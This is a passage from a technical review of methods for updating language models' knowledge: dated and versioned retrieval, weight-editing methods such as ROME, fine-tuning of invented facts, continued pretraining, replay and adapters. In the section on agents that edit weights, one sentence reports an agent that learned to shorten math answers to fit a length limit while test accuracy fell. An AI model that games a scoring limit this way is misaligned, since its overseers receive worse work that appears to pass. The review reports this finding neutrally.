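Changing the search to favour recent pages helped only partly. It cut the chance of finding an outdated page among the top five results from 88% to 50%, but it also cut the chance of finding a current one from 87% to 70%. Favouring recent pages can bring up irrelevant ones and leave out older ones that are still right. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) found that retrieval worked better than putting all the documents in the input, but that both could do worse than giving the model no documents. It proposes organising the facts as they arrive and indexing them over time.

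### Dates, expiry and versions

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that adding dates to a passage without changing its text had little effect on models' answers, but that large models responded almost perfectly when told the date the evidence stopped applying. Labeling an entry "valid until June 2026" is therefore much more useful than labeling it "written in March 2026". But the author of an entry rarely knows when it will expire, so someone has to go back and add the label after the fact changes, the same maintenance that nobody did for the hospital's amiodarone alert.

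Software can mark some outdated facts automatically. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes a memory that stores facts in the same three-part form as the LMLM's database. When a new entry has the same subject and relation as an old one but a different value, a fixed rule marks the old one as superseded, and the search stops returning it. On four tests with changing facts, such as software settings, this method was 95–100% accurate, compared with 20–47% for ordinary retrieval. Yadav designed the comparison and works for the company that makes the product, so the reported gain should be discounted somewhat. The rule also suits only facts that have one value at a time, such as a company's registration number. A company may have several directors, so adding a second should not mark the first as superseded.

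A system can also restore a retired fact by mistake. Suppose it reads the notice that delists the bank's shipping company, then reads the original listing again. If it sorts entries by when it read them, it will treat the old listing as the newest. A rule against restoring retired facts would prevent this, but it would need an exception for a genuine decision to list the company again. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) tests memories on such rereadings and reversals, and warns that a model told to prefer recent statements can still pick the wrong value. It also notes that a system can lower its count of stale answers simply by refusing more questions.

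Some questions have to be answered from an old entry. If a regulator asks whether the bank should have stopped a payment in March, the bank needs the sanctions list as it stood in March. Programmers who maintain software written for an older release likewise need the documentation for that release. Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025), in *VersionRAG*, asked 869 questions about software documentation with many versions. When they asked about a setting in version 2.0 of one program, ordinary retrieval ranked the 2.0 page last of seven, because version 2.0 did not have the setting and the later pages described it in detail.

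GPT-5.4 mini answered 40.5% of the questions correctly with ordinary retrieval. Labelling each passage with its document and version, and searching only the version the question was about, raised this to 85.5%. Dates would not have worked in place of version labels, because developers often maintain several versions at once. For example, Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day.

Most of the remaining errors were on questions about when something changed. If a feature appears in version 3.13 of a manual but not in version 3.12, the text may not identify it as new. Stuhlmann and colleagues used software to compare each pair of consecutive versions and store the differences as separate entries, which raised overall accuracy to 94.4%. On 355 versions of five amended British laws, the full system raised accuracy from 24.5% to 74.8%. The researchers chose many questions that depend on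 versions, so an ordinary help desk would gain less.

This approach requires people to keep the old versions. When Stuhlmann and colleagues removed about three quarters of them, the system's accuracy at identifying the exact version in which a feature changed fell from 82% to 20%. It could still usually identify the two remaining versions between which the change had happened.

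## Writing single facts into a model's weights

An operator who cannot move facts out of a model's weights can try to edit them in place. A program computes a small change to the weights so that the model, for example, names a company's new chief executive but otherwise behaves as before. Keeping the rest of the model's behaviour intact is hard because many facts share the same weights.

### How learning one fact damages another

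The problem appears even in a network with two weights, which takes inputs x₁ and x₂ and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose fact A requires the input (1, 0) to give 1. If both weights start at zero, the smallest change that fits A sets w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0.

For fact B, the input (1, 1) should give 0, but the network gives 1. Changing either weight by the same amount has the same effect on this output, so the smallest correction lowers each by 0.5. The weights become (0.5, −0.5). The output for B is now correct, but the output for A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

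This loss was avoidable, since the weights (1, −1) fit both facts. But they are a distance of 1 from the old weights, while (0.5, −0.5) is only about 0.71 away, and a training step that uses B alone moves to the nearer point. This is a small example of catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the two inputs overlap. If B's input had been (0, 1), learning B would have changed only w₂, and the model would still fit A.

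A language model has billions of weights, so some settings very probably fit both its old facts and a new one. Training on the new fact alone does not steer the weights toward those settings, so the model may lose old facts. Mixing in old examples helps, as in the bank's retraining. The same problem arises on a larger scale when developers train on large batches of new text.

### ROME

In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published ROME, a method for changing one fact without retraining on old ones. It treats one matrix of weights in the network as a lookup table. When the model reads "The president of the United States is", the matrix receives a list of numbers k that represents the subject, and returns another list, Wk, that helps determine the answer. ROME first uses gradient descent to find the output v that would make the model give the new answer. It then changes the matrix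 W so that k produces v:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The term v − Wk is the error to correct. C summarises a sample of the inputs that the matrix already handles, by summing the product of each input and its own transpose. Multiplying k by C⁻¹ steers the change away from directions in which those inputs lie. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying problem as finding the change that disturbs the old outputs least while getting the new one exactly right.

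In the two-weight example, C comes from A's input (1, 0), so it has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. This matrix has no inverse, so one adds a small number, say 0.01, to both diagonal entries. For B's input, C⁻¹k is then about (0.99, 100), and dividing by kᵀC⁻¹k gives about (0.01, 0.99). The error is −1, so the new weights are about (0.99, −0.99), which is close to (1, −1) and required no further training on A. The answer for B is 0, and the answer for A is 0.99 instead of 0.5.

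### Thousands of edits

ROME protects only the inputs used to compute C, which come from what the model knew before its first edit. An example with a third weight shows why this fails after several edits. Suppose the weights are (1, −1, 0), which fit A and B, and a new fact D requires the input (1, 1, 1) to give 1. If C still comes from A alone, the formula leaves the first weight almost unchanged and splits the correction between the other two, giving about (1, −0.5, 0.5). These weights fit A and D, but the answer for B moves from 0 to 0.5. If C also included B's input, the formula would put nearly the whole correction on the third weight, giving about (1, −1, 1), which fits all three facts.

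Some later methods add earlier edits to the protected set, which helps, but apparently not enough. Liu and colleagues applied 10,000 edits, one after another, to a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights. AlphaEdit, which protects earlier edits, did much better than MEMIT, which does not. Both still failed after 2,000 edits, when the model lost the edited facts and much of its general command of language. When the researchers instead computed all 10,000 changes together, the model still worked.

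Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the weights can drift. In the worst case, the size of the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits if the method ignores earlier edits, and with the logarithm of that number if it protects them. If the method computes all the edits together, the size does not grow with their number. Liu and colleagues also derive a formula that adds edits one at a time and produces the same weights as computing them together, apart from rounding errors.

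Joint calculation should also make edits easier to withdraw. An operator who keeps the original weights and a list of every edit can remove an edit from the list and recompute the rest. The edited weights then serve as a compiled copy of a knowledge base, and a reviewer can inspect the list instead of the weights. This works only if the operator treats the list as the authoritative record, which makes the process less simple than editing the weights directly.

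Reported limits for recent methods range from a few dozen edits to 50,000. In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) made 50,000 edits in sequence and kept an overall score above 0.93, while earlier methods broke down or got much worse before 10,000. HoReN leaves the original weights alone and attaches a table of keys and values to one layer, so it is better described as a small knowledge base inside the network, though a person can't read it. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts and shows examples in which both early and recent edits survive 20,000 updates. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) attributes the stability of some long-running methods to a normalisation step, without which performance collapses immediately.

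Other tests are less encouraging:

- *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested how well edited models follow instructions. With its own new method, a Llama model scored 67.3% after 20 edits and 59.2% after 40.
- *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy dropped sharply by 50 edits with every method. Models edited by fine-tuning did better on recent edits than on early ones, a sign of forgetting. One method designed for long sequences did about equally badly on both.
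- *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used ROME itself on an unusual type of language model. About 99% of the edits still worked after 100, but the score for generalisation had fallen to 70–80% after only ten, before partly recovering.

The tests probably explain much of this range. The 50,000 and 20,000 edits used a collection of short factual questions, such as which river a certain ferry crosses. A method can do well on these by storing an answer for each question, which is easier than using a changed fact in a new context.

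### Edits compared with retrieval

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, tested editing at a realistic scale. They compared successive copies of Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, from February to July 2024 and turned the changes into 506,035 questions with answers. Existing language models got about 82% of them wrong. The researchers also tested whether edited models could handle rewordings, leave similar facts alone and combine two changes. For example, a model that has learned that the podcast is named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod should be able to say which company's product the podcast is named after.

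Editing methods transferred poorly to this scale. Retrieval could do better, and so could ordinary fine-tuning combined with merging (averaging the weights of different versions of the model), even on the goals that editing researchers had set. However, Thede and colleagues note that retrieval takes more computation per answer and performs poorly on questions that combine facts.

The collection averages about 3,350 changes a day, so a method that fails after 2,000 edits would fail within a day if someone applied them all. Few operators need all of Wikidata. A company correcting 30 facts a year could stay within the limits of many methods, but it could also easily add 30 rows to a database.

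### Twenty invented facts

Fine-tuning can also write single facts into a model's weights. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught twenty invented facts to a version of the open-weight model Qwen3 with four billion weights. One was that a metal called zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a small add-on to the weights and merged it into the model before starting on the next.

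The experiment compared two ways of teaching a model a fact. One repeated the same statement many times in two formats, and the other used 24 varied examples, which were rewordings of the fact, questions and answers about it, descriptions of a consequence, or contrasts with common knowledge. The test questions were new in both cases. Some tested recall of the fact, and others required the model to apply it, for example to decide whether a zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading gave credit only for answering the actual question, while lenient grading could also give credit for stating the relevant fact.

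Right after learning a fact by repetition, models scored 26–28 percentage points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading. They could recite the fact but often could not use it. When models learned from varied examples instead, the gap was 3–4 points.

After teaching all twenty facts, the researchers tested the models on the first nineteen. Under strict grading, the model taught by repetition answered 1% of the questions correctly, and the model taught with varied examples answered 46%. On a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%. The researchers also tried distillation, in which the model learns to imitate the answers it gives when the fact is in its prompt. This retained between 13% and 31%, depending on the version.

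O'Neill and colleagues also tried to prevent interference by pushing each add-on to use different directions in the weights from earlier ones. This reduced the overlap but barely helped the model remember. On questions that required using a fact, it scored 46.7% with the technique and 44.4% without it. The two-weight example may therefore be too simple to explain what went wrong here.

#### The same facts in the prompt

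Placing a fact in the prompt worked much better than training it into the weights. Under lenient grading, the original model answered 4% of the questions correctly without the fact and 91% with it. The researchers later took the model they had taught with varied examples and put each of its twenty facts in the prompt. Its strict accuracy was 77% on questions that required using the fact. From its weights alone, it answered about 46% of such questions correctly for the first nineteen facts.

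This comparison somewhat favours the prompt, because the researchers always supplied the right fact, while a real retrieval system has to find it. But the gap is large, and twenty facts would easily fit in a prompt.

Training the facts in also made the model worse at other tasks. Its average score on 100 unrelated questions, mostly mathematics and general knowledge, fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Its accuracy at using new invented facts placed in its prompt fell from 83.3% to 73.9%. So in a system that combines both methods, frequent writes to the weights may make the model worse at using its knowledge base.

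#### Later facts decide what survives

The researchers tested whether a fact lasts longer if the model learned it well to begin with. They taught the model one fact, then ten others, and varied the method for each stage. They did this for 24 original facts. The table shows strict accuracy on the original fact at the end.

| Original fact | Ten later facts taught by repetition | Ten later facts taught with varied examples |
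|---|---|---|
| Taught by repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Taught with varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How the model learned the original fact made no clear difference to retention, but teaching the later facts with varied examples raised it by about 38 points. Teaching a fact carefully once therefore doesn't protect it, because one careless series of later updates could still make it unusable.

It is less clear why varied examples do so much better. Training on one repeated sentence also changed the weights more overall, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting, so the size of the update may explain part of the difference. The facts were invented and mostly contradicted what the model knew, and the main tests used a small model, so real updates to a larger model might last longer.

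#### What remains of a forgotten fact

The researchers also measured the probability the model assigned to a plain statement of each fact. They scaled this so that 0 was the value before the model learned the fact and 1 was the value right after. In 54 cases where a fact was taught by repetition, the model later failed every question about it, yet the median value was still 0.69, meaning that most of the increase in probability remained.

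About 69% of the wrong answers in these cases contained material from a fact taught later. For example, a model asked about zorvathine might answer with something it had later learned about an invented animal. This suggests that new facts partly block access to old ones instead of erasing them. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is indirect, because they did not show that anyone could recover the lost answers.

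It seems possible to recover a fact after an edit like ROME's. O'Neill and colleagues cite work by Holmov and colleagues (2026), who reversed over 70% of ROME and MEMIT edits by masking fewer than 10% of the edited weights. This is useful for an operator who wants to undo an edit, but worrying for one who edited the model to remove someone's personal information, because the information may still be recoverable even if the model no longer gives it when asked.

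### Damage to related facts

An edit can also change answers it was not meant to change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, studied which facts are most at risk. They built a graph of 432,562 checked facts, in which two facts are neighbours if they mention the same person, place or thing. They fine-tuned four models, with 2 to 31 billion weights, on false replacements, such as that the capital of France is Lyon. To limit unintended changes, they included hundreds of unrelated questions with correct answers in the training data.

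For each distance from the changed fact, from one to five links, they calculated a flip rate:

flip rate = facts that became wrong ÷ facts that were right before the update

Flips occurred at all five distances. Across about 139,000 pairs of a changed fact and a neighbour that the model had previously got right, about 36% of the neighbours became wrong. This rate is very high, but it may overstate the damage from a normal update because these updates were false. A model updated to treat Lyon as France's capital might reasonably change a few related answers.

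Zhang and colleagues found that, among facts a model already answers correctly, popular ones flipped more often than obscure ones in all four models. Earlier research had suggested that obscure facts were the most fragile, because they are hard for models to learn and retain. The study measured a fact's popularity by how many facts in the graph share its answer, so a fact whose answer is Paris is more popular than one whose answer is a village. Changing a popular fact also tended to cause more errors elsewhere, but this pattern was clear in only one model and noisy in the rest.

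Confusion between similar names explains little of this. Pairs with nearly identical names had a flip rate of about 63%, but they made up less than 1% of the total. An operator who checks only facts with similar names after an edit will miss most of the damage. It would be better to also check well-known facts several links away. Zhang and colleagues also reduced forgetting by making the model keep its original answers to a small set of popular questions during training.

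### Can a reviewer read a weight edit?

A reviewer can see what changed by reading a database row, but a ROME edit changes a whole matrix of numbers, which the reviewer cannot understand without a separate record of the edit's purpose. Several projects published in November 2026 have AI agents edit weights by writing short programs, which are much easier to read than the matrix.

In *Weight Coding*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to the weights of a model that finds images for Pinterest users. Claude tried changes such as scaling a group of weights or resetting them to their default values. It measured the effect of each change on one day's data and discarded changes whose effect reversed on other days. Engineers then tested the best candidates on data from days Claude had not used, ran trials with real users, and decided what to release.

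One edit reset 128 numbers in two layers to their defaults and raised the share of relevant images that the model ranked in its top ten by 10.1 percentage points. The best combination raised it by 15.0 points and used about a quarter of the computing time of an ordinary round of fine-tuning. With another, adjustable kind of edit, changing one number moved the share of recent images among the top ten from 2% to 70%.

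A reviewer can easily understand "reset these 128 numbers" and undo it. The best combination is harder to review because it changed about 67,700 numbers, some of which came from an automated search. Hou and colleagues can only conjecture that even the simple edit helped because training had left parts of the model badly balanced, so a reviewer may know what an edit changed without knowing what it will do.

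The edits also interfered with each other. One edit gained 14 points alone and another gained about 9, but together they gained only 10, probably because both corrected the same problem. The team had to search again with both edits in place to reach a gain of 15. XCON's engineers had similar trouble with patches that were sound individually, but Pinterest could measure the combined result with a single score.

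*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* describes a Qwen model with 27 billion weights that edits itself the same way. The model studied its failed answers to mathematics problems, many of which ran out of space before reaching a conclusion. It wrote code to change some of its weights, compared the results with the original, and either submitted or withdrew the edit. In the first eight sessions that ended with a check on reserved problems, it withdrew the edit five times. Its best edit added 0.5 to one type of weight in many layers and raised accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 points.

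Because each edit is a program, other people can examine its parts separately. The model repaired a deliberately damaged copy of itself by changing 20 matrices, which raised accuracy from zero to 33%. When the researchers applied only the change to the one damaged matrix, accuracy rose to 55%, so the other 19 changes had made the repair worse. This would have been much harder to discover after ordinary fine-tuning.

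However, every session started from the original weights, and each successful edit replaced the previous one. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about the effects of accumulating such edits, which caused problems for ROME and its successors. The researchers recommend that a person confirm every new version before use.

A description of an edit can also be wrong. In an earlier demonstration by Takehi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stopped a small model from repeating itself endlessly. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* describes that edit as removing one direction from the model's internal signals. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, examined the published weights and found that the edit was

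W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

where u is the direction in question. Subtracting the signal along u once would remove it. Subtracting it six times leaves −5 times the original, so the edit reversed the signal and made it stronger. Syed could check this because the edit was small and had a simple form. A reviewer should do the same, and not rely on a summary.

None of this yet provides a readable way to update facts. Pinterest's edits changed how a model ranks images, and the Qwen model's edits mostly helped it finish its answers. In *Edits Without Abilities*, Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026) had an agent edit a small document-reading model and found that the edits changed its formatting but could not teach it to read Arabic handwriting. On mathematics, the agent learned to shorten answers to fit a length limit, and accuracy on a separate test fell from 24.8% to as low as 17.1%.

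*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) comes closer to editing facts. The researchers gave agents 16 examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and asked them to edit a small model's weights so that it could do the task without examples in its prompt. The agents' completed edits were about as accurate as fine-tuning. Many were also readable, and a typical one added a detector for the question's format and a signal that triggered the task. In 37 of 47 cases, the part of the edit that the researchers could interpret was enough to preserve its accuracy.

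The same structure explains the edits' main weakness. When the researchers phrased the questions differently, accuracy with one agent's edits fell to 13%, while the unedited model with examples in its prompt still scored 89%. The detector responded only to the original format. A reviewer could have predicted this by reading the edit, which is an advantage over fine-tuning. When Skianis and Likas showed the agents four phrasings and told them that all four would count toward the score, average accuracy across the phrasings rose from 32% to 78%. But the typical edit then changed almost nine million numbers, so the edits lost much of the simplicity that had made them readable.

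Hou and colleagues say that engineers must retest even a readable edit before reusing it on a new version of the model, and still need procedures for deciding when to keep, revise or withdraw it.

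## Continuing a model's training as the world changes

In continued pretraining, developers resume a model's original training on a large body of text published after its knowledge cutoff (the date when its training data ends), instead of writing facts into it one at a time. They don't have to work out which facts have changed. Forgetting is still a risk, but recent tests find much less of it than the experiments on single facts did.

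### Six models and sixteen months of web pages

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six open-weight models with one to eight billion weights. The cutoff was December 2023 for five of them and August 2024 for the sixth, Gemma 3. The new text came from Common Crawl, a project that regularly copies a large sample of the web. The researchers used pages collected between March 2024 and June 2025 (starting in mid-August 2024 for Gemma) and kept those with high scores for educational value, which left about six billion tokens.

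They tested the models on true/false and multiple-choice questions that software generates from daily news. For most of the models, about 25,000 questions concerned events before the cutoff and 9,700 concerned later ones. The table shows changes in macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that resembles accuracy but gives equal weight to each possible answer, so a model can't do well by always answering "yes".

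| Model | Original training tokens per weight | Change on newer events | Change on older events |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion weights | 555 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1,870 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 2,000 | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2,800 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

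Scores on older events improved in five of the six models, although the improvement in Llama 3.1 rounds to zero. When the researchers repeated the training of two models, scores moved by up to 0.015, so the smallest changes in the table mean little. Models with less original training per weight tended to gain more, perhaps because they had more left to learn. This pattern is plausible but uncertain, since there were only six models and one was a clear exception.

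The models also took thirteen tests of general ability, such as science questions and arithmetic. Every model's average stayed within 0.01 of its original score, but scores on individual tests changed more. The larger OLMo 2 model fell from 64% to 58% on commonsense questions and from 92% to 88% on arithmetic, but rose from 79% to 84% on a set of yes/no questions. An operator who uses a model for one job should therefore test it on that job, since its performance there may drop even if the average doesn't.

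### How much of the gain is new knowledge

Öncel and colleagues wrote another set of questions from pages published after all of the training text. Five of the six models improved on these too. The average gain across all six was 0.028, compared with 0.043 on the main set of newer events. The researchers take this as evidence that the models had not simply memorised articles. But much of the improvement therefore appeared on events the models could not have read about. Some of it may come from familiarity with the people and topics of the period, or from getting better at this kind of question. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ. Still, a bank that needs its model to know a particular new regulation can't assume that continued pretraining will teach it.

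The averages also don't show how many correct answers the models lost. On true/false questions about older events, the smaller OLMo 2 model changed 20.0% of its answers from wrong to right and 12.3% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 7.7 points. Many of these were probably changed guesses, because the original model got only 55% of such questions right and guessing would give about 50%. Llama 3.1 started at 74%, so it had more real knowledge to lose. It changed 8.2% of its answers from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong.

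Across 191 pairs of measurements, covering different models and training settings, the researchers found a rough relationship:

share of answers lost = 0.60 × share of answers gained + 0.025

An update that corrects 20% of the answers typically spoils about 14.5%. One that corrects only 5% typically spoils 5.5% and leaves the model slightly worse. No setting produced large gains with almost no losses.

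Some losses may be recoverable. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that retraining only an updated network's output layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into words, restored much of the performance that had seemed lost. This fits the evidence from the twenty-fact experiment that new facts can block access to old ones without erasing them. Users still receive wrong answers until the model is repaired, so the finding matters more for repairing a model than for deciding whether to release it.

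### Why this causes less forgetting than teaching single facts

Only 30–40% of the addresses in each newer web collection were new to Common Crawl. It had visited the rest before, and some of those pages had not changed. Training on the new collection therefore repeated much of what the models had already learned. Öncel and colleagues consider this repetition the main reason that scores on older events improved. They argue that the overlap is realistic, because a developer who downloads a fresh copy of the web will get the same mixture of old and new pages.

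The text was also far more varied than the training material in the twenty-fact experiment. News about an election appears in reports, summaries and discussions of its consequences, with different wording each time. Training on varied examples in that experiment preserved earlier facts much better than training on repeated sentences. Most of the experiment's invented facts also contradicted what the model had already learned, whereas most new web text is compatible with it.

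Part of the contrast probably comes from how the researchers measured knowledge, because choosing between "true" and "false" is easier than producing a fact and using it in an answer. Continued pretraining also cannot guarantee that the model learns a particular fact, which was the purpose of the single-fact methods.

### Settings and repeated rounds

More text did not help much. Two of the three models tested scored the same with a set of 40 billion tokens that had a lower quality standard as they did with the six-billion-token set, and the third scored slightly higher. Training Gemma on the smaller set seven times made almost no difference. In the two models that the researchers followed through training, most of the benefit came in the first third of the run.

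The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, mattered more. Gemma's knowledge of news peaked at a rate of about 0.00003. At ten times that rate, its news scores had collapsed, though its average on the general tests was still rising. Öncel and colleagues recommend about 0.00003 to developers who mainly want current facts, but that advice may not apply to other models. At almost the same rate, the smaller OLMo 2 model's news score fell slightly, from 0.45 to 0.44, while a rate of 0.000001 raised it to 0.50.

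A deployed model needs repeated updates, so the researchers also trained the Llama model with three billion weights on three six-month periods in turn. Its score on events before 2024 rose from 0.536 to 0.552 after the first round, then fell to 0.535 after the third. On events from the first half of 2025, the model scored 0.589, almost the same as the 0.591 from training on all three periods at once. These results are encouraging, but three rounds are too few to show what would happen after thirty.

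### Mixing in old data

When new text doesn't contain enough old material, developers can add some deliberately, which researchers call replay. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, tested replay and other remedies over a much longer period. They trained models on 114 monthly Common Crawl collections in order, from May 2013 to July 2024. Each model was trained on 110 billion tokens from the first month, and the remaining token budget was divided equally among the later months.

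The table shows results for models with three billion weights and a total budget of 440 billion tokens. Each number compares a model's predictions of unseen web text with those of a model trained from scratch on all the months. A value of 0.08 means the model gave the correct next token about 8% less probability on average than the comparison model did, and a negative value means it did better.

| Method | Text from earlier months | Text from the current month |
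|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| New text only, with smaller steps over the years | 0.058 | −0.002 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| Half new text, half old | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Half new text, half old, with smaller steps over the years | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Equal amounts from every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| A fresh model about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 |

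Replay removed nearly all of the forgetting, and no method without it removed nearly as much. But the training mixture still has to include enough new text. When each month supplied an equal amount, the current month made up only 1% of the training text by the hundredth month, and the model did worse on current text.

Smaller amounts of replay can also be useful. *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) describes models that predict the airflow around cars. When a model was trained on 31 cases of a new kind, also replaying 10% of the old cases cut its errors on the original kind by 16–21%, almost half the 36–42% reduction from replaying all of them. Choosing a diverse set of old cases was at most slightly better than choosing them at random.

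Old data can also teach a model things that are no longer true. In Li and colleagues' tests, replay improved predictions of answers to mathematics questions and of the documentation for NumPy, a software library from 1995. It made predictions worse for PyTorch, a library released in 2016, because many of the replayed pages were older than the library. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly against treating retention as the goal, because it can slow a model's adaptation in a changing environment. Examples of old disguises remain useful to the bank's screener because criminals can use those disguises again. But a superseded tax rate is useful only for questions about the past, and replaying pages that state it could lead a model to keep giving it as the current rate.

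### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to prevent forgetting without replaying old data. It adds a penalty to the training error:

L = L_new + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here L_new is the error on the new data, wᵢ is a weight and wᵢ* is its value before the update. Fᵢ estimates how strongly the model's performance on earlier data depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The same change adds more to the penalty when the weight is important to earlier data. In the two-weight example, only the first weight matters to fact A, so the penalty would hold it at 1 and the second weight would move to −1, which fits both facts.

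Elastic weight consolidation works less well in large models, where weights usually serve many purposes at once. In the monthly tests, it reduced forgetting by about a third and made the model worse at current text, while training on a mix that was half old text reduced forgetting by more than 90%. *DRAP* (2026) reports a similar weakness in robots that learned three sets of tasks in sequence. The method preserved more of the second set than ordinary fine-tuning did, but did little to protect the first. It may be worth using when old data is unavailable, but on this evidence it should not be the only safeguard for a model that will receive many updates.

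### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix of weights W, the updated matrix is

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where B and A are two thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank), and α scales the change. If W has 2,048 rows and columns, it contains about 4.2 million numbers. With a rank of 128, B and A together contain about 524,000, or one eighth as many.

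Öncel and colleagues found that adapters with a rank of at least 128 taught Gemma about as much as training all the weights, and the larger ones came close for a Llama model. The adapters used less memory but took about as long to train. They did not avoid the trade-off between gained and lost answers, so freezing the original weights does not prevent forgetting. The frozen weights still contain the old knowledge, but the adapter changes the model's answers.

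The main advantage for an operator is that removing the adapter restores the earlier model exactly. As with other retraining, though, the operator has to remove the whole update at once.

### Reinforcement learning and how far a model moves

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate supplied answers, while in reinforcement learning the model produces its own answers and a program rewards the good ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on a robot task and, using a language model with three billion weights, on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings so they could compare forgetting at the same level of success on the new task. Reinforcement learning left earlier abilities nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning substantially weakened them as it improved performance on the new task.

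They traced the difference to how far training had moved the model's answers from the original ones. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(y) · log(p(y)/q(y))

where p(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, q(y) is the updated model's probability, and the sum covers all possible answers.

In one of their experiments, a small network was given a handwritten digit and had to answer with any even digit if it was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original network is given a 4 and answers "4" with probability 60%, "0" with probability 20% and an odd digit with probability 20%. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers, so it might raise them in proportion, to about 74% and 25%, leaving 1% for odd digits. The KL divergence is then about 0.43. If the fine-tuning examples all happen to use "0"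 for even digits, the network might instead end at 98% for "0", 1% for "4" and 1% for odd digits. Either way it is right about 99% of the time, but the divergence in the second case is about 2.74.

The KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71% in the language models. When the researchers constructed fine-tuning examples that kept the divergence as small as possible, fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning also worked about as well as reinforcement learning. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm.

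This is useful because a developer can measure the divergence on the new task alone, without a list of everything the model might forget. However, reinforcement learning works only if the model occasionally produces a good answer to reward. A model that has never encountered the name of a company's new chief executive will almost never guess it. The method is therefore better suited to improving behaviour and skills than to adding facts, and the experiments did not test it on facts that had changed.

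### Cost compared with training from scratch

The alternative to these remedies is to train a new model on old and new data together. Li and colleagues compared their monthly updates with seven models trained from scratch, one roughly every two years. Training the seven took 1.16 trillion tokens in total, 2.6 times the 440 billion used for the continually updated model. With replay and gradually smaller steps, the updated model predicted old web text about as well as the models trained from scratch. It predicted current text better, because a model trained from scratch could be almost two years out of date before the next one replaced it.

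The saving depends on the developer needing a current model many times. The last of the seven models used 220 billion tokens, half as many as the whole series of monthly updates, so a developer who wanted a single model in July 2024 would have done better to train it once.

Training from scratch also produced better models in some ways. The fresh models were better at NumPy documentation. On 22 general tests, the last fresh model scored 50.6%, against 50.1% for the best continually updated model and 49.3% for the version that forgot the least old web text. These gaps are small, but no method of updating matched retraining on every test. The models were small by current standards, and the researchers did not count the cost of storing old data for replay.

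A more recent comparison concerns a much smaller kind of model, a router that selects which of many AI models should handle a request. *Continual Model Routing in Evolving Model Hubs* (2026) reports that updating the router took 47% less computation than retraining it from scratch, though with some gap in accuracy. The estimated saving would exceed $170,000 a year in a deployment 50 times larger than the test. A small company with one router would save a few thousand dollars, and retraining from scratch might be worth the money to avoid forgetting.

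### A factory that cannot keep its old data

Replay requires access to old data, which some companies cannot store because of its volume or rules on its use. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (*Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, 2026) developed a method called ReCL for this situation and tested it at the German engineering company Bosch. One task was predictive maintenance, or estimating from sensor data when a machine will need attention. The data came from a high-volume precision-machining process, and a further test used streaming data from Bosch machines.

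ReCL recovers approximate training examples from the model's weights. Training a network to separate two classes tends to place the boundary between them as far as possible from the nearest examples. Those examples largely determine the final weights, so a program can work backwards from the weights to inputs that would have produced them. ReCL then mixes these reconstructed inputs with the new data, as in ordinary replay.

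Janetzky and colleagues report large gains on the Bosch data, a public industrial dataset and three standard image datasets. Developers can combine ReCL with other methods for reducing forgetting. The gains are specific to classification and sensor data, and reconstructing the training text of a large language model would be much harder.

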